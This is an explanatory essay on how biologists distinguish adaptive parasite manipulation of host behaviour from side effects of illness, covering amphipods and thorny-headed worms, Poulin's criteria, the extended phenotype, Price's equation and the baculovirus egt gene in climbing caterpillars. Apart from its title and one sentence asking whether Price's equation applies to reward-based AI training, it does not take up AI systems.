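# Host manipulation by parasites: how biologists tell a selected effect from a side effect, and whether their tests work on AI systems

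## What is host manipulation, and why is a change in behaviour not proof of it?

Host manipulation is a change in an animal's behaviour or appearance that a parasite causes and that raises the parasite's fitness, roughly the number of its offspring that survive to reproduce. Some biologists also require that natural selection favoured the change because of that effect. Parasitologists have reported manipulation by worms, fungi, protozoa, wasps and viruses, in hosts from snails to rats. Since about 1990 they have also argued over how many of these reports are correct, because an infected animal that behaves oddly may only be ill, and its illness can help the parasite by accident.

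*Gammarus lacustris* is an amphipod, a shrimp-like animal that lives on the bottom of ponds and lakes, avoids light and feeds on debris. When something disturbs a healthy amphipod, it dives for the dark bottom. In 1972 the parasitologists Holmes and Bethel described a different response in amphipods carrying larvae of *Polymorphus paradoxus*, an acanthocephalan or thorny-headed worm. Infected amphipods moved towards light and, when disturbed, skimmed along the surface until they met a floating object, then clung to it. In a tank experiment they published in 1973, amphipods with a single larva spent 88 per cent of their time clinging to vegetation in the bright zone, against 2 per cent for uninfected ones. Mallards feed mainly at the surface, and in a later experiment, which Maynard (1999) recounts in *Parasite-Altered Behaviors in Acanthocephalan/Amphipod Systems*, they ate infected amphipods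 in preference to healthy ones.

The worm's life cycle, which Balanean (2010) describes in *Effects of acanthocephalan parasites on colour and carotenoid quantities*, explains why this matters to the parasite. An amphipod accidentally swallows the worm's eggs with its food. The larva bores through the gut wall into the body cavity and grows there into a cystacanth, a lemon-shaped stage with both ends folded inside, which develops no further in the amphipod. If a duck or muskrat eats the amphipod, the cystacanth comes free, attaches to the intestinal wall with a spiny proboscis, and matures. The adults then mate and the females release eggs. The amphipod is the worm's intermediate host, in which it develops, and the duck or muskrat is its definitive host, in which it reproduces sexually. The worm's passage from one to the other when the definitive host eats the intermediate host is called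 trophic transmission. A predator that eats the amphipod but in which the worm cannot continue its life cycle is called a dead-end host.

If an amphipod dies uneaten, the worm inside it leaves no offspring, so anything that makes a duck more likely to eat the amphipod raises the worm's fitness. Thomas, Moore and colleagues (2007), in *Parasites that Manipulate Their Hosts*, describe an early tendency to assume that every change in a parasitised animal benefited the parasite, without testing other explanations.

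### Three explanations of one change

In a 1999 review of parasites' effects on their hosts, the parasitologists Poulin and Thomas sorted the explanations of any change after infection into three and called each "difficult to distinguish from the others". The change may be an adaptation of the parasite, whose genes alter the host in ways that benefit the parasite. It may instead be an adaptation that helps the host clear the infection, outlast it or limit the harm. Or it may be a by-product of illness that benefits neither except by luck.

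If the amphipod's rise to the surface is an adaptation of the worm, it should begin only once the larva has become a cystacanth, because a younger larva dies if a duck swallows its host. Maynard reports that Bethel and Holmes checked this in 1974 and found that the altered behaviour appeared only once the larva had reached that stage. An adaptation should also take the amphipod to where the right predator feeds, as the rise to the surface does.

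The timing is good evidence of manipulation, but it isn't proof. The cystacanth is also the last and most developed stage the amphipod carries, so the symptoms could well appear at the same point if the growing worm simply became more of a burden or leaked more of something into its host's blood.

If rising to the surface is an adaptation of the amphipod, infected amphipods that rise should live longer, breed more, or lose the worm more often than infected ones that stay down. A very similar case shows why biologists take this possibility seriously, even though ducks eat amphipods that rise. Copepods, which are tiny crustaceans, become more active and easier to catch when they carry larvae of the tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus*, and sticklebacks, the tapeworm's next host, prefer to eat infected copepods. This looks like manipulation. In 1998 Jakobsen and Wedekind gave copepods a choice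 between water that smelled of sticklebacks and water that smelled of both sticklebacks and other copepods. Healthy copepods chose the water that smelled of other copepods, presumably because a crowd dilutes the risk to each member. Infected copepods avoided it, and the hungrier they were, the more they did so. One interpretation is that the tapeworm drains its host, which then takes risks to find food it doesn't have to share. Maynard concludes that the experiment cannot show whether this boldness began as a strategy of the parasite or of the host. She adds that a preference for stickleback-scented water over plain water would have been strong evidence that it was the parasite's, but that nobody ran that test.

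Hunger probably doesn't also explain the amphipods' behaviour, since their food lies on the bottom and they leave it. An experiment on isopods infected with a different thorny-headed worm supports this sort of reasoning. The shelters were made of leaf, which isopods eat, but the infected animals still spent more time away from them and closer to predators. Rising might still benefit the amphipod in some other way, which researchers could test by comparing infected amphipods that rise with infected ones that do not, in water without ducks.

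The by-product explanation is the hardest to rule out, because illness can affect an animal in almost any way. In its simplest form, it predicts a general decline, such as a weak, slow amphipod that any predator could catch. Field crickets that carry larvae of the fly *Ormia ochracea* mate less, lay fewer eggs and fight less, and manipulation isn't needed to explain this, since the larvae are eating the crickets' muscle and fat. The infected amphipods do not fit this pattern well, because they swim to a particular place and grip what they find there.

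*Polymorphus marilis*, a close relative of *P. paradoxus*, infects the same amphipod, but Maynard notes that it causes only slight changes in the response to light and none in the escape response. Its definitive hosts are the lesser scaup and the redhead, ducks that dive for their food, so sending an amphipod to the surface would do little to help the parasite reach them. If carrying any thorny-headed worm were enough to send an amphipod upwards, both species should do it. *P. marilis* is not milder in every respect, since Balanean found that it disturbs the amphipod's colour more than *P. paradoxus* does. Still, this is only one pair of species, and they may differ in ways unrelated to their definitive hosts.

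The by-product explanation remains plausible because a side effect can look purposeful. Helluy and Holmes noticed in 1990 that infected amphipods cling with abdomen curled and legs flexed, a posture resembling the one that the nerve-signalling chemical serotonin produces in lobsters. When they injected healthy amphipods with serotonin, the animals clung. Injecting octopamine, which has the opposite effect in lobsters, suppressed clinging in infected amphipods. Male amphipods already cling to females in much the same way before mating, so the two researchers proposed that the worm acts on an existing nerve pathway. Maynard points out that the injections show that serotonin is sufficient to produce the posture, but not that the worm works through it. Her own microscopy adds some support for a link with serotonin. Nerve cords from amphipods with *P. paradoxus* had more visible storage points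 for serotonin than those from uninfected amphipods, while infection with *P. marilis* made no such difference. But if the host already has the complete behaviour, a fairly crude disturbance of its chemistry, of the kind one expects from disease, might trigger it.

The disturbance might even come from the host's own defences. In a related amphipod, *Gammarus insensibilis*, a flatworm larva lodges in the brain, and birds eat more of the infected animals. Helluy and Thomas (2010), in *Parasitic manipulation and neuroinflammation*, asked whether immune cells in the amphipod's nervous system help change its reflexes. If they do, the three explanations overlap. The host's response to an injury would produce the symptom and the parasite would benefit, whether or not selection had ever shaped the parasite to provoke that response.

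### Weak points in the evidence

Before asking whether a parasite evolved to change its host's behaviour, biologists need to know that the infection caused the change. Many studies can't show this because they compare animals that caught their infections in the wild. Poulin and Thomas warn that odd behaviour in such animals may be a cause of the infection rather than a consequence. An amphipod with unusual habits might feed where the water holds more worm eggs, and an observer who later found worms in it could wrongly conclude that they had changed its behaviour. Only experimental infection of animals assigned at random avoids this problem.

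The other is that a predator may take more infected prey for some reason besides their behaviour. The worm *Pomphorhynchus laevis* matures in fish, and its larva shows through the body wall of its amphipod host as an orange spot. In 1997, Bakker and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the spot from that of the behaviour by painting the amphipods. In some trials, every amphipod had a brown dot, so that all were the same colour. In others, the uninfected ones had an orange dot and the infected ones had a brown dot that hid the worm. Sticklebacks appeared to respond both to the colour and to the infection itself. Balanean reports two criticisms, that the paint did not match the colour of real worms and that the stickleback is not this worm's proper definitive host. When Kaldonski and colleagues repeated the idea in 2009 with matched paint and brown trout, a proper host, colour made no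 difference. Behaviour could still explain why predators take more infected prey, but so could loss of stamina.

### Adaptation and fortuitous benefit

Even if the worm causes the change in the amphipods, the change exposes them to ducks, and the worm benefits, the change may not be an adaptation. That depends on whether it evolved because it benefited the worm's ancestors. The American biologist George Williams gave the classic warning against confusing a present benefit with an adaptation in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). His example was a fox that runs repeatedly along its own tracks in the snow. As the zoologist Richard Dawkins retells it, the fox's paws flatten the snow and make each journey easier than the last, but it would be wrong to say that they are adapted to flattening snow. Paws inevitably flatten snow, and although the fox benefits, that benefit does not help explain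 why foxes have the paws they have. Williams called adaptation an "onerous concept" that biologists should invoke only when the evidence requires it.

In *Sex and Death*, the philosophers of biology Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) distinguish adaptations from adaptive traits. An adaptation is a trait that exists because natural selection favoured one or more of its effects. An adaptive trait is one that increases fitness now. Some adaptations are no longer adaptive, and some traits that arose as side effects are adaptive.

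Maynard describes a scenario, proposed by critics in the 1990s, in which a change in behaviour begins as a side effect. A parasite may first have moved into its host's nervous system because the immune system could not reach it there. Once inside, it could have disturbed the host's behaviour just by taking up space. If the right predator then ate the disturbed host more often, the parasite gained a second advantage, which was not why it had moved there. This scenario could fit the flatworm that lives in the brain of *Gammarus insensibilis*. In Helluy's 1983 field collections, 86 per cent of the amphipods caught at the surface had larvae in their heads, compared with 18 per cent of those caught at the bottom, so the larva's position is clearly associated with the behaviour. These figures don't show whether selection favoured that position because of its effect on behaviour. *P. paradoxus*,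 which stays in the body cavity, would need a different side-effect explanation.

Thomas and colleagues point out that a parasite may have inherited its effect on hosts from an ancestor and may no longer benefit from it. An experiment that shows no benefit today therefore does not prove that there never was one. Parasitologists have proposed formal criteria for telling selected effects from side effects, of which Robert Poulin's are the best known. Whichever criteria they use, they have to infer what happened long ago from what they can measure now.

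### Where biologists report manipulation

Poulin's 2010 review distinguishes four situations in which researchers have reported manipulation. The amphipods are an example of the first, in which the parasite needs a predator to swallow its host. Other parasites need their host to go somewhere. Hairworms grow up inside land insects but live as adults in water, and crickets with mature hairworms seek out water and jump in. Parasites carried by blood-feeding insects can change how the insect feeds. The single-celled parasite *Leishmania* obstructs the gut of the sand fly that carries it, and the fly, unable to get a full meal, probes again and again. Finally, some parasites leave young that need protection. Healthy tobacco hornworms, which are caterpillars, eat the cocoons of a parasitic wasp if someone glues them to their backs, but a hornworm from which wasp larvae have just emerged hardly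 feeds or moves, and leaves the cocoons alone. The sand fly's blocked gut and the caterpillar's lethargy seem at least as likely as the amphipod's behaviour to be by-products of infection.

"Manipulation" does not imply in any of these cases that the parasite intends anything. The worm's larva has no nervous system when it hatches. On the stricter definition, the term means that some worms happened to differ from others in a way that sent their amphipods upwards, more of those worms reached a duck, and they passed the difference on to their offspring until it was common. The genes that selection favoured are in the worm, but the behaviour that made them successful is the amphipod's. Dawkins coined the term "extended phenotype" for this arrangement.

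## How can one organism's behaviour be an effect of another's genes?

Biologists usually define an organism's phenotype as the effects of its genes on its own body and behaviour, such as eye colour or the way it escapes a predator. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins argued that they had no good reason to exclude effects outside the body. If he was right, an amphipod's rise to the surface can belong to the phenotype of the worm inside it, in the same sense as the worm's own proboscis does.

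### Dawkins's argument

According to Dawkins, as quoted in Lanke (2019), *The Extended Phenotype by Richard Dawkins*, adaptations benefit "the active, germ-line replicator" rather than the individual organism. A replicator is anything that leaves copies of itself, most importantly a gene or small piece of genetic material. It is active if its nature affects how many copies it leaves, and germ-line if those copies can pass to later generations, as genes in eggs and sperm can but genes in skin cannot. Selection acts on genes only indirectly. Replicators are, in the words Lanke quotes, "judged by their phenotypic effects", meaning that a gene becomes more or less common than its rivals because of what it does.

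By "a gene for red eyes", geneticists mean that flies with one version of the gene have redder eyes than flies with another version, other things being equal. Building a red eye takes a great many genes and a suitable environment. In the same way, a gene "for" a behaviour is one whose different versions make a difference to that behaviour.

A gene's effects on behaviour are very indirect even within one body. Dawkins says that a gene directly controls only the making of a protein. The protein changes the chemistry of a cell, which may change how a nervous system responds to light, and that in turn changes how an animal moves. Biologists still count the movement as phenotype. Caddis larvae live in streams, inside tubes that they make by gluing small stones together. A gene that affected a larva's choice of stones would affect the strength of its tube, and predators would eat more of the larvae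 with weak tubes, just as they would if the tube were a shell that the larva had grown. Dawkins sees no reason to count such a shell as phenotype but the tube as environment.

If a gene's effects can extend to stones, they can also extend to another living thing. Galls are growths that insects induce on plants as shelter for their young. The plant grows the gall from its own tissue, but Cloutier (2013), reviewing the essay collection *Host manipulation by parasites*, notes that related insects induce similar galls on different plants. Differences between galls therefore follow differences between the insects, whose genes control the process. Darwin wrote that he could not explain by natural selection a structure made "for the good of another species". On Dawkins's account, natural selection can explain the gall because the genes it favoured are the insect's.

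Dawkins's "central theorem of the extended phenotype" is that an animal's behaviour tends to maximise the survival of the genes for that behaviour, whether or not those genes are in the animal that performs it. Most students of social behaviour had instead adopted a rule of thumb from the biologist William Hamilton, that animals behave so as to maximise their "inclusive fitness" rather than their individual fitness. According to the *London Review of Books*, in its review of *The Extended Phenotype*, inclusive fitness adds to an individual's own offspring any extra offspring that relatives raise with its help, scaled by how closely related they are. If someone helps a sister to raise a child she would not otherwise have, that child counts half as much as one of their own. An amphipod that clings to floating weed in front of a duck doesn't follow Hamilton's rule, since neither it nor its relatives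 gain. If the worm's genes cause the clinging, a biologist who wants to predict it has to take those genes into account.

How much the interests of parasite and host conflict depends largely on how the parasite reaches its next host. The bacterium *Wolbachia*, which Cloutier also discusses, lives inside insects and other arthropods and passes to the next generation in the mother's eggs. When an infected female breeds, both she and the bacterium benefit. Males do not pass it on, and in some hosts it gives genetic males female anatomy and behaviour.

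### What the argument needs

None of this makes any particular host behaviour an extended phenotype. Selection can shape a host's behaviour through a parasite's genes only if parasites differ in ways their offspring inherit, those differences cause hosts to behave differently, and the differences in behaviour affect how many offspring the parasites leave.

An equation that George Price published in 1970 makes the link between behaviour and offspring exact. Its selection term is:

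change in mean *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / mean *w*

In a population with one parasite in each host, *z* is the behaviour a parasite induces, such as the height at which an infected caterpillar dies, and *w* is the parasite's fitness, the number of descendants it leaves. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the average of *w* times *z*, minus the product of their averages. It is positive if parasites whose hosts die higher up tend to leave more descendants, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The covariance is divided by mean fitness because the change in average height depends only on relative fitness. If every parasite left twice as many descendants, the covariance would double, but the average height would change by the same amount.

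Suppose that half the viruses in a forest make their caterpillars die two metres up and leave three descendants each, while the other half let their caterpillars die on the ground and leave one each. Mean height at death is one metre, mean fitness is two and the covariance is one, so the equation gives a rise of half a metre. Counting descendants gives the same answer, because three quarters of the next generation make their caterpillars die two metres up, which puts the new mean at one and a half metres.

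In most uses of the equation, *w* and *z* belong to the same individual. Here *z* is the caterpillar's height and *w* is the virus's fitness, and the algebra still holds. The equation also has no term for genes, so one can ask whether it describes the reward-based training of an AI system.

Price's full equation has a second term, which accounts for differences between parents and offspring. Suppose the viruses are all alike, and some caterpillars die higher only because they started on taller trees. The viruses in those caterpillars may still leave more descendants, but the next generation of caterpillars will die at one metre on average, as before. The second term is then minus half a metre and cancels the gain.

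A covariance can also be positive when height doesn't benefit the virus. A variant that kept its caterpillar alive longer might produce more virus and, separately, leave the corpse higher up. Mean height would then rise even though selection was favouring something else. This is a real possibility in the best-studied case.

### A virus gene and a climbing caterpillar

Cloutier remarked in 2013 that nobody had yet shown for manipulated behaviour the kind of genetic control known in galls, but there was already one good candidate. Caterpillars of the European gypsy moth normally hide from birds by day in bark crevices or soil, and climb to the leaves to feed at night. When a baculovirus, a type of insect virus, is about to kill them, they climb to the top of the tree and die there. The corpse liquefies and releases millions of virus particles, which rain washes down. The condition has been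 known for over a century as tree-top disease. In *A Gene for an Extended Phenotype*, Hoover, Grove and colleagues (2011) compared it with the behaviour of ants infected by a fungus, which clamp their jaws on a leaf vein before they die, and set out to find a gene responsible.

Their candidate was *egt*, which encodes EGT, an enzyme that inactivates the insect's moulting hormone by attaching a sugar to it. Caterpillars normally stop feeding now and then to moult. The review *Baculoviruses* (2013) describes how infected ones keep feeding and grow larger than normal before they die. A milligram of their tissue can contain more than 10 million occlusion bodies, the particles that start new infections when other caterpillars swallow them.

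Hoover and colleagues infected newly moulted caterpillars with one of six viruses. Two were natural strains with a working *egt* gene. In two others, the researchers had disrupted *egt* by inserting an unrelated gene, bacterial in one and human in the other. In the last two, they had removed the bacterial gene and restored *egt*. Control caterpillars received an injection without virus. Each caterpillar lived alone in a tall plastic bottle, with food at the bottom and a screen to climb.

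Caterpillars with natural and disrupted viruses behaved alike through the early and middle phases of infection. Late in the infection, those with the natural strains stayed high and died there, while those whose virus lacked *egt* went back to the bottom and died there. Caterpillars whose virus had regained the gene also died high up. The disrupted viruses carried two different insertions, so an inserted gene is unlikely to have caused the change. Accidental damage elsewhere in the virus is also an unlikely cause, because restoring *egt* restored the behaviour.

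This is strong evidence that a heritable difference between viruses causes a difference in what caterpillars do. It is much weaker evidence about the virus's fitness, because Hoover and colleagues relied on earlier work for the claim that rain spreads virus from a high corpse, and they did not count how many new caterpillars each kind of virus infected. In the terms of Price's equation, they showed that *z* depends on a virus gene but did not measure *w*. They also raised another possible explanation, that infected caterpillars with less moulting hormone might be less sick and so able to look for leaves for longer.

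### The same gene in other moths

Ros, van Houte and colleagues (2015), in *Baculovirus-induced tree-top disease*, asked whether *egt* plays the same part in other baculoviruses, using AcMNPV, which infects both the beet armyworm and the cabbage looper. Caterpillars infected with a version that lacked *egt* still died high up. Silkworms are another exception. Deleting *egt* from the silkworm's own baculovirus does not alter the behaviour of infected larvae, according to the introduction of *High-resolution analysis of baculovirus-induced host manipulation in the domestic silkworm, Bombyx mori*.

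The beet armyworm also has its own specialist virus, SeMNPV, and here *egt* does matter, apparently because it keeps the larva alive long enough to climb. In *Parasitic Manipulation of Host Behaviour*, Han, van Houte and colleagues (2015) describe keeping infected larvae in glass jars 12 centimetres high, lit from above, and recording their height twice a day. Larvae with the natural virus stayed low for about 52 hours, then climbed, and began to die at about 67 hours. Larvae whose virus lacked *egt* began to die at 43 hours, and almost all of them were dead before the others started to climb. Putting the gene back restored both the later death and the climb. The researchers also made a virus from which they had removed only the gene's start signal, so that infected cells still copied the gene into RNA but did not make its enzyme. Those larvae also died early and low, so the effect seems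 to depend on the enzyme itself. Han and colleagues think that other viral genes are probably needed to cause the climbing.

They also suggest a different explanation for the original result, that *egt* prevented the caterpillars' normal descent rather than making them climb. Gypsy moth caterpillars feed in the canopy and move down the tree to moult. Those that the natural virus stops from moulting would stay up and die there, while those infected with a virus lacking *egt* would go down to moult as usual and die at the bottom. This fits what Hoover and colleagues saw in the bottles, where larvae infected with the virus lacking *egt* returned to the bottom late in the infection, but confirming it would take an experiment that separated moulting from climbing.

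In Dawkins's sense, *egt* is still a gene for dying high up in these two pairs of virus and moth, because caterpillars die lower down when researchers remove it. This holds however indirectly the gene acts. But selection may not have favoured *egt* for that effect. Han and colleagues note that almost all baculoviruses of moths and butterflies carry the gene, including some in which deleting it does not change how high the caterpillars climb. Its effect on moulting looks like a better explanation of why it is so common, since a caterpillar that does not moult goes on eating, and a larger caterpillar can produce more virus. In that case, the place of death could be a by-product of a gene that selection favoured for its effect on growth.

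The climb may still be an adaptation that depends on other genes. In an earlier experiment that Han and colleagues describe, beet armyworms with SeMNPV died at the top of the jar if the light came from above and at the bottom if it came from below. Light did not affect the vertical movements of uninfected larvae. If the virus merely delayed death, we would not expect infected larvae to move towards the light. Another viral gene, *ptp*, makes infected caterpillars of some species wander more, and deleting it from AcMNPV reduces the wandering without reducing the climb. At least some of these behavioural changes therefore have separate genetic causes.

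### How far the phenotype extends

Hoover and colleagues used "extended phenotype" for any case in which a gene in one organism has phenotypic effects on another. But in *Extended Phenotype – But Not Too Extended* (2004), a reply to three critics, Dawkins accepted something as an extended phenotype only if it is a candidate for being an adaptation that benefits the gene variants responsible for differences in it. He excluded human buildings on these grounds. An architect's genes may well have some influence on a building, but whether it succeeds or falls down does not change how common those genes become.

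One of the three, Kevin Laland, defends niche construction theory, which is about how organisms alter the environments in which they and their descendants live. Wells writes in *The extended phenotype(s)* that this theory places an animal's artefacts in its environment, where they can exert selection on the builder and its descendants, while Dawkins groups them with the builder's genes. The same contrast arises for parasites' influence on hosts. Dawkins's main complaint was that "niche construction" covers both changes that are adaptations and changes that are by-products of how an organism lives. He proposed calling the by-products "niche changing".

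His limit excludes much of what parasites do to hosts. Even if genetic differences between the fly larvae that infest field crickets affected how much the crickets mated, the reduced mating would not be part of the larvae's phenotype in this narrower sense unless it could plausibly benefit the genes that cause it. For *egt*, it is unclear whether the height of the corpse benefits the gene or just accompanies something that does.

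### Where such effects begin

Selection can only favour variants that already exist, so a parasite must have some effect on its host before selection can refine that effect. In the book that Cloutier reviewed, Thomas, Rigaud and Brodeur consider two origins for altered host behaviour. Most studies assume that the parasite drives the change from the start, but the host may drive it instead. An infected animal may forage or mate more to make up for the harm done by the infection, and the parasite happens to benefit. Selection can then favour parasites that increase the effect. In Cloutier's account, the second origin seems more likely because parasites descend from free-living ancestors, and the first parasites probably survived by accident in a host's gut or body cavity, with no special means of controlling the host.

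In the same book, Stearns suggests that manipulation evolves when a parasite stage that once dispersed by itself settles in a potential next host and comes to depend on the host for some of what it used to do alone. He adds that coevolution eventually erases the traces of how this started. If so, a biologist may find every gene involved in a manipulation today and still not know whether the parasite or the host changed first.

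### What the framing leaves open

Dawkins presents the extended phenotype as a way of looking at facts that biologists already have. In a short fantasy, *The Extended Phenotypics Institute*, he imagines a research institute in 2032 with a laboratory of Parasite Extended Genetics. He writes that everyone knows parasites manipulate their hosts, and that the laboratory's geneticists differ from other biologists only in studying variation in host behaviour as a phenotype of parasite genes. He compares this change of view to the way a Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube, can be seen from either of two angles. The geneticists also do not mind which organism a gene comes from, so they study the influence of the host's own genes on the behaviour too.

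Describing an infected cricket's jump into water as the hairworm's extended phenotype does not settle whether the worm's genes cause the jump. Cloutier points out that the cricket may survive, having rid itself of the worm, and that a habit of bathing to get clean might explain the facts more simply. The worm benefits equally on either account. In Cloutier's summary of another chapter, Adamo argues that a benefit to the parasite is never enough, and that biologists should not be satisfied until someone has identified and tested the mechanism by which the parasite changes its host's behaviour. The *egt* experiments come closer to that standard than most, since they identify a gene and the enzyme it makes, but they do not show whether any virus lineage kept the gene because of where the caterpillar died.

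## What tests separate adaptive manipulation from a side effect, and how often are they run?

After Holmes and Bethel described their amphipods in 1972, parasitologists reported altered behaviour in many other infected hosts and usually explained it as an adaptation of the parasite. Critics began to press other explanations in the late 1980s. Poulin wrote in *Manipulation of host behaviour by parasites* (2000) that this period culminated in two reviews. In the first, Moore and Gotelli (1990) critically examined the manipulation hypothesis in light of how the species are related. In the second, *Adaptive changes in the behaviour of parasitized animals* (1995), Poulin complained that investigators often called a change adaptive "based on their intuition and not on rigorous criteria".

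Intuition is a poor guide to whether a symptom is manipulation, because anyone who knows a parasite's life cycle can think of a way that almost any symptom would help the parasite. If infected prey move more, predators will notice them sooner, and if they move less, predators will catch them more easily. If a biologist would call either change manipulation, seeing one of them is very little evidence that the parasite manipulates its host.

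### Poulin's four criteria

According to Poulin, a change in an infected host counts as an adaptation only if it is complex, shows signs of "purposive design", and raises the fitness of either the parasite or the host. A change is also more likely to be an adaptation if it has arisen independently in several lineages.

Complexity suggests adaptive manipulation because illness easily makes an animal slow or hungry but seldom produces several changes that work together. For example, one nematode has to get from an ant into a bird. Hafer-Hahmann (2026), in *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites*, describes its hosts as ants masquerading as berries, perched in plain view of birds. Looking like a berry would achieve little if the ant stayed under a leaf, and perching in the open would probably be less effective without the disguise.

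But a complicated effect can have a simple cause. The serotonin injections in amphipods suggested that a crude disturbance might set off a whole routine the host already had. Some of the complexity may also lie in how people perceive the effect. Only an experiment with birds can show whether they see the berry that people see. The criterion can also miss simple adaptations, since selection may favour a parasite whose only effect is to make a copepod swim slightly more.

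"Purposive design" means that the details of the change match what the parasite needs in order to reach its next host, not that the parasite has a purpose. Timing is one of the easiest details to check. The tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus* and the nematode *Camallanus lacustris* both pass from copepods to fish, and both must grow inside the copepod for some time before they can infect a fish. *Inter- and intraspecific conflicts between parasites over host manipulation* (Hafer and Milinski, 2016) reports that these worms reduce the risk that a predator eats the copepod while they are still growing, and increase it once they can infect a fish. A well-timed change could still be a side effect, though, because the worm's burden on its host may grow over the same period, as it may in the amphipods.

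Side effects are unlikely to take the same form repeatedly in parasites that evolved separately, so such a pattern is evidence of adaptation. Hairworms and mermithid nematodes belong to different phyla and are only distantly related, yet both grow inside land arthropods that go into water, which the worms need after they emerge. Herbison, Evans and colleagues (2019) reasoned in *A molecular war* that similar changes in the hosts' brains would be even stronger evidence, because distantly related hosts are very unlikely to respond to infection with identical side effects.

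The researchers dissected 2,538 sandhoppers, which are small crustaceans, and 1,302 earwigs, and found mermithid worms in only 23 and 46 of them. For each species, they chose four brains from animals with the longest worms, four from animals with the shortest and four from uninfected animals, and measured their proteins. In both species, infection was associated with changes in proteins that help supply energy and proteins that affect connections between nerve cells. Earlier studies of crickets and grasshoppers infected with hairworms had found changes in proteins with similar functions.

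The similarity is between broad classes of protein, which many kinds of stress might alter in an arthropod's brain. The earwig result is also weaker than the design suggests. Two of the four brains from earwigs with long worms had protein profiles like those from earwigs with short worms, so the researchers moved them into the short-worm group. The late-stage comparison therefore relies on two brains that the researchers selected because their proteins looked different. Herbison and colleagues also froze the animals as soon as they caught them, so they have no record of whether those with long worms had begun to seek water.

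Hosts of different parasites can also behave alike because they face the same difficulty. If long worms that fill a small animal's body left it short of water, the hosts of two kinds of worm would both look for water, even if neither kind had evolved a way to send them there.

Poulin's remaining criterion is a demonstrated gain in fitness. For a parasite that a predator must swallow, the usual test is to offer infected and uninfected prey to the next host and count which it eats, as in the experiment where mallards ate infected amphipods in preference to healthy ones. Other parasites need other measurements. The crypt-keeper wasp develops inside a second wasp, which lives in a chamber in an oak stem. The infected host cuts an exit hole, plugs it with its own head and dies. In *Tales from the crypt*, Weinersmith, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed experimentally that this benefits the crypt-keeper,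 which otherwise has to cut its own way out. They remark that few studies of manipulation measure the parasite's fitness.

A fitness test can mislead if it leaves out part of the parasite's natural environment. Suppose that 50 per cent of worms that have no effect on their amphipod hosts end up in ducks, where they reproduce, 30 per cent end up in fish, where they die, and the rest die in hosts that are never eaten. Another kind of worm makes its hosts easier for both predators to catch, but fish usually catch them first, so 40 per cent of these worms end up in ducks and 60 per cent in fish. In a tank with only ducks, the ducks would eat more of the altered amphipods, but in the lake the worms that altered them would leave fewer offspring.

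Even if a parasite gains from an effect in the wild, that current benefit doesn't show that selection produced the effect. Williams's fox, for example, benefits from walking on snow it has already flattened, but its feet did not evolve to flatten snow. The other criteria try to address this by looking for marks that past selection would have left.

Poulin applied his criteria to the published cases and found that few met more than two of them. Some of the changes were very complex and fitted their presumed function extremely well, but most were simple increases or decreases in something the host already did. He saw some suggestions of convergence between distantly related groups but wanted more evidence. Most of the changes had not been shown to benefit either the parasite or the host.

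A reported case could fail the fitness criterion because the parasite gained nothing or because nobody had checked. The lack of checking was clearly common, so Poulin's finding does not show that most reported cases are side effects. It is better evidence about the state of research in 1995 than about parasites, and Poulin later took a less demanding view of what should count as manipulation.

### Three ways to get the evidence

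In *Host Manipulation by Parasites: A Look Back Before Moving Forward*, Poulin and Maure (2015) list three practices that researchers had recommended since the early days of the field: infecting hosts experimentally instead of collecting infected ones, testing whether the altered behaviour improves transmission, and finding the mechanism by which infection alters behaviour.

Experimental infection rules out the possibility that the odd behaviour came before the parasite. Curing animals at random can serve the same purpose when infecting them is difficult. Finnerty, Shine and Brown (2018), in *Survival of the feces*, studied a cane toad lungworm whose larvae leave in the toad's faeces and need moisture to survive. They caught 49 toads, some infected and some not, and gave a random selection of each group a deworming drug and the rest a salt solution. Treating some uninfected toads let them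 check whether the drug itself changed behaviour. Compared with toads the drug had cured, infected toads that kept their worms chose warmer places and left wetter faeces in moister sites. Warmth increased the worms' egg output, and larvae survived better in damp conditions.

This is good evidence that the worms cause the changes. Finnerty and colleagues also conclude that the changes probably arose as adaptive manipulation, because they help the parasite rather than harm it. But cold-blooded animals often seek warmth when infected, and this "behavioural fever" can help them survive. The lungworm's higher output suggests that warmth is not a good defence against this parasite. The toad's response could still be a defence, since a general reaction to infection may work against some parasites and not others.

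Infection may also change a host's behaviour merely by putting a foreign object inside it. *Xenos vesparum* is an insect that lives in the abdomen of paper wasps, and infected wasps abandon their nests and gather at sites where the parasite mates. *Zombies without puppeteers* describes a study in which researchers put sterile nylon filaments into the abdomens of healthy worker wasps to see how fighting a parasite affects them. The wasps with implants tended to use less energy, and in a field enclosure they were also more likely to leave their nests. At least part of the desertion by infected wasps may therefore be a response to any foreign object in the abdomen. This response does not by itself explain why infected wasps gather where they do, but researchers who compared only infected and uninfected wasps would have attributed all of the desertion to the parasite.

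A predation test checks whether a behaviour that looks dangerous for the host really delivers the parasite to its next host. Poulin and Maure call a demonstration of greater transmission under realistic conditions the "acid test of adaptive manipulation". That seems too strong, because a behaviour can increase transmission by accident. But if infected prey are no more likely to be eaten by the right predator, there is little reason to believe that the behaviour is now an adaptation for transmission.

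Studies of mechanism can help to separate manipulation from a side effect, because they trace how infection leads to the behaviour. They may find a substance that the parasite makes, or a general immune reaction that any wound would trigger. Herbison, Lagrue and Poulin (2018), in *The missing link in parasite manipulation of host behaviour*, write that the vast majority of studies report physiological changes in infected hosts without connecting them to the parasite. Researchers then cannot tell changes that the parasite imposes from the pathology of infection, and they rely on a narrative instead.

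When an infected animal behaves oddly and its brain chemistry has changed, the chemistry might have caused the behaviour, the behaviour might have changed the chemistry, or illness might have caused both. Lafferty and Shaw (2013), in *Comparing mechanisms of host manipulation across host and parasite taxa*, add that parasites act on nervous, hormonal and immune systems so interconnected that it is difficult to isolate one pathway. The *egt* experiments avoided much of this difficulty by altering a single gene.

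### How often researchers use them

Poulin and Maure compiled the published research on host manipulation by worms that reach their next host when it eats their current one. By 2014 there were 288 empirical studies, covering 138 combinations of host and parasite species. Researchers had run a predation test for 26 of the 138 (19 per cent) and had looked for a mechanism in fewer than 20 per cent. Poulin and Maure conclude that, for the great majority of these worms, biologists had tacitly assumed the manipulation was adaptive.

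The share of studies using experimental infections rose from zero in the 1970s to about half in the 1990s, then fell to less than 10 per cent in the first half of the 2010s. Poulin and Maure attribute much of the fall to researchers taking up new pairs of species, for which nobody had worked out how to infect animals in the laboratory. They also mention practical and ethical difficulties with predation tests, particularly when the prey is a vertebrate.

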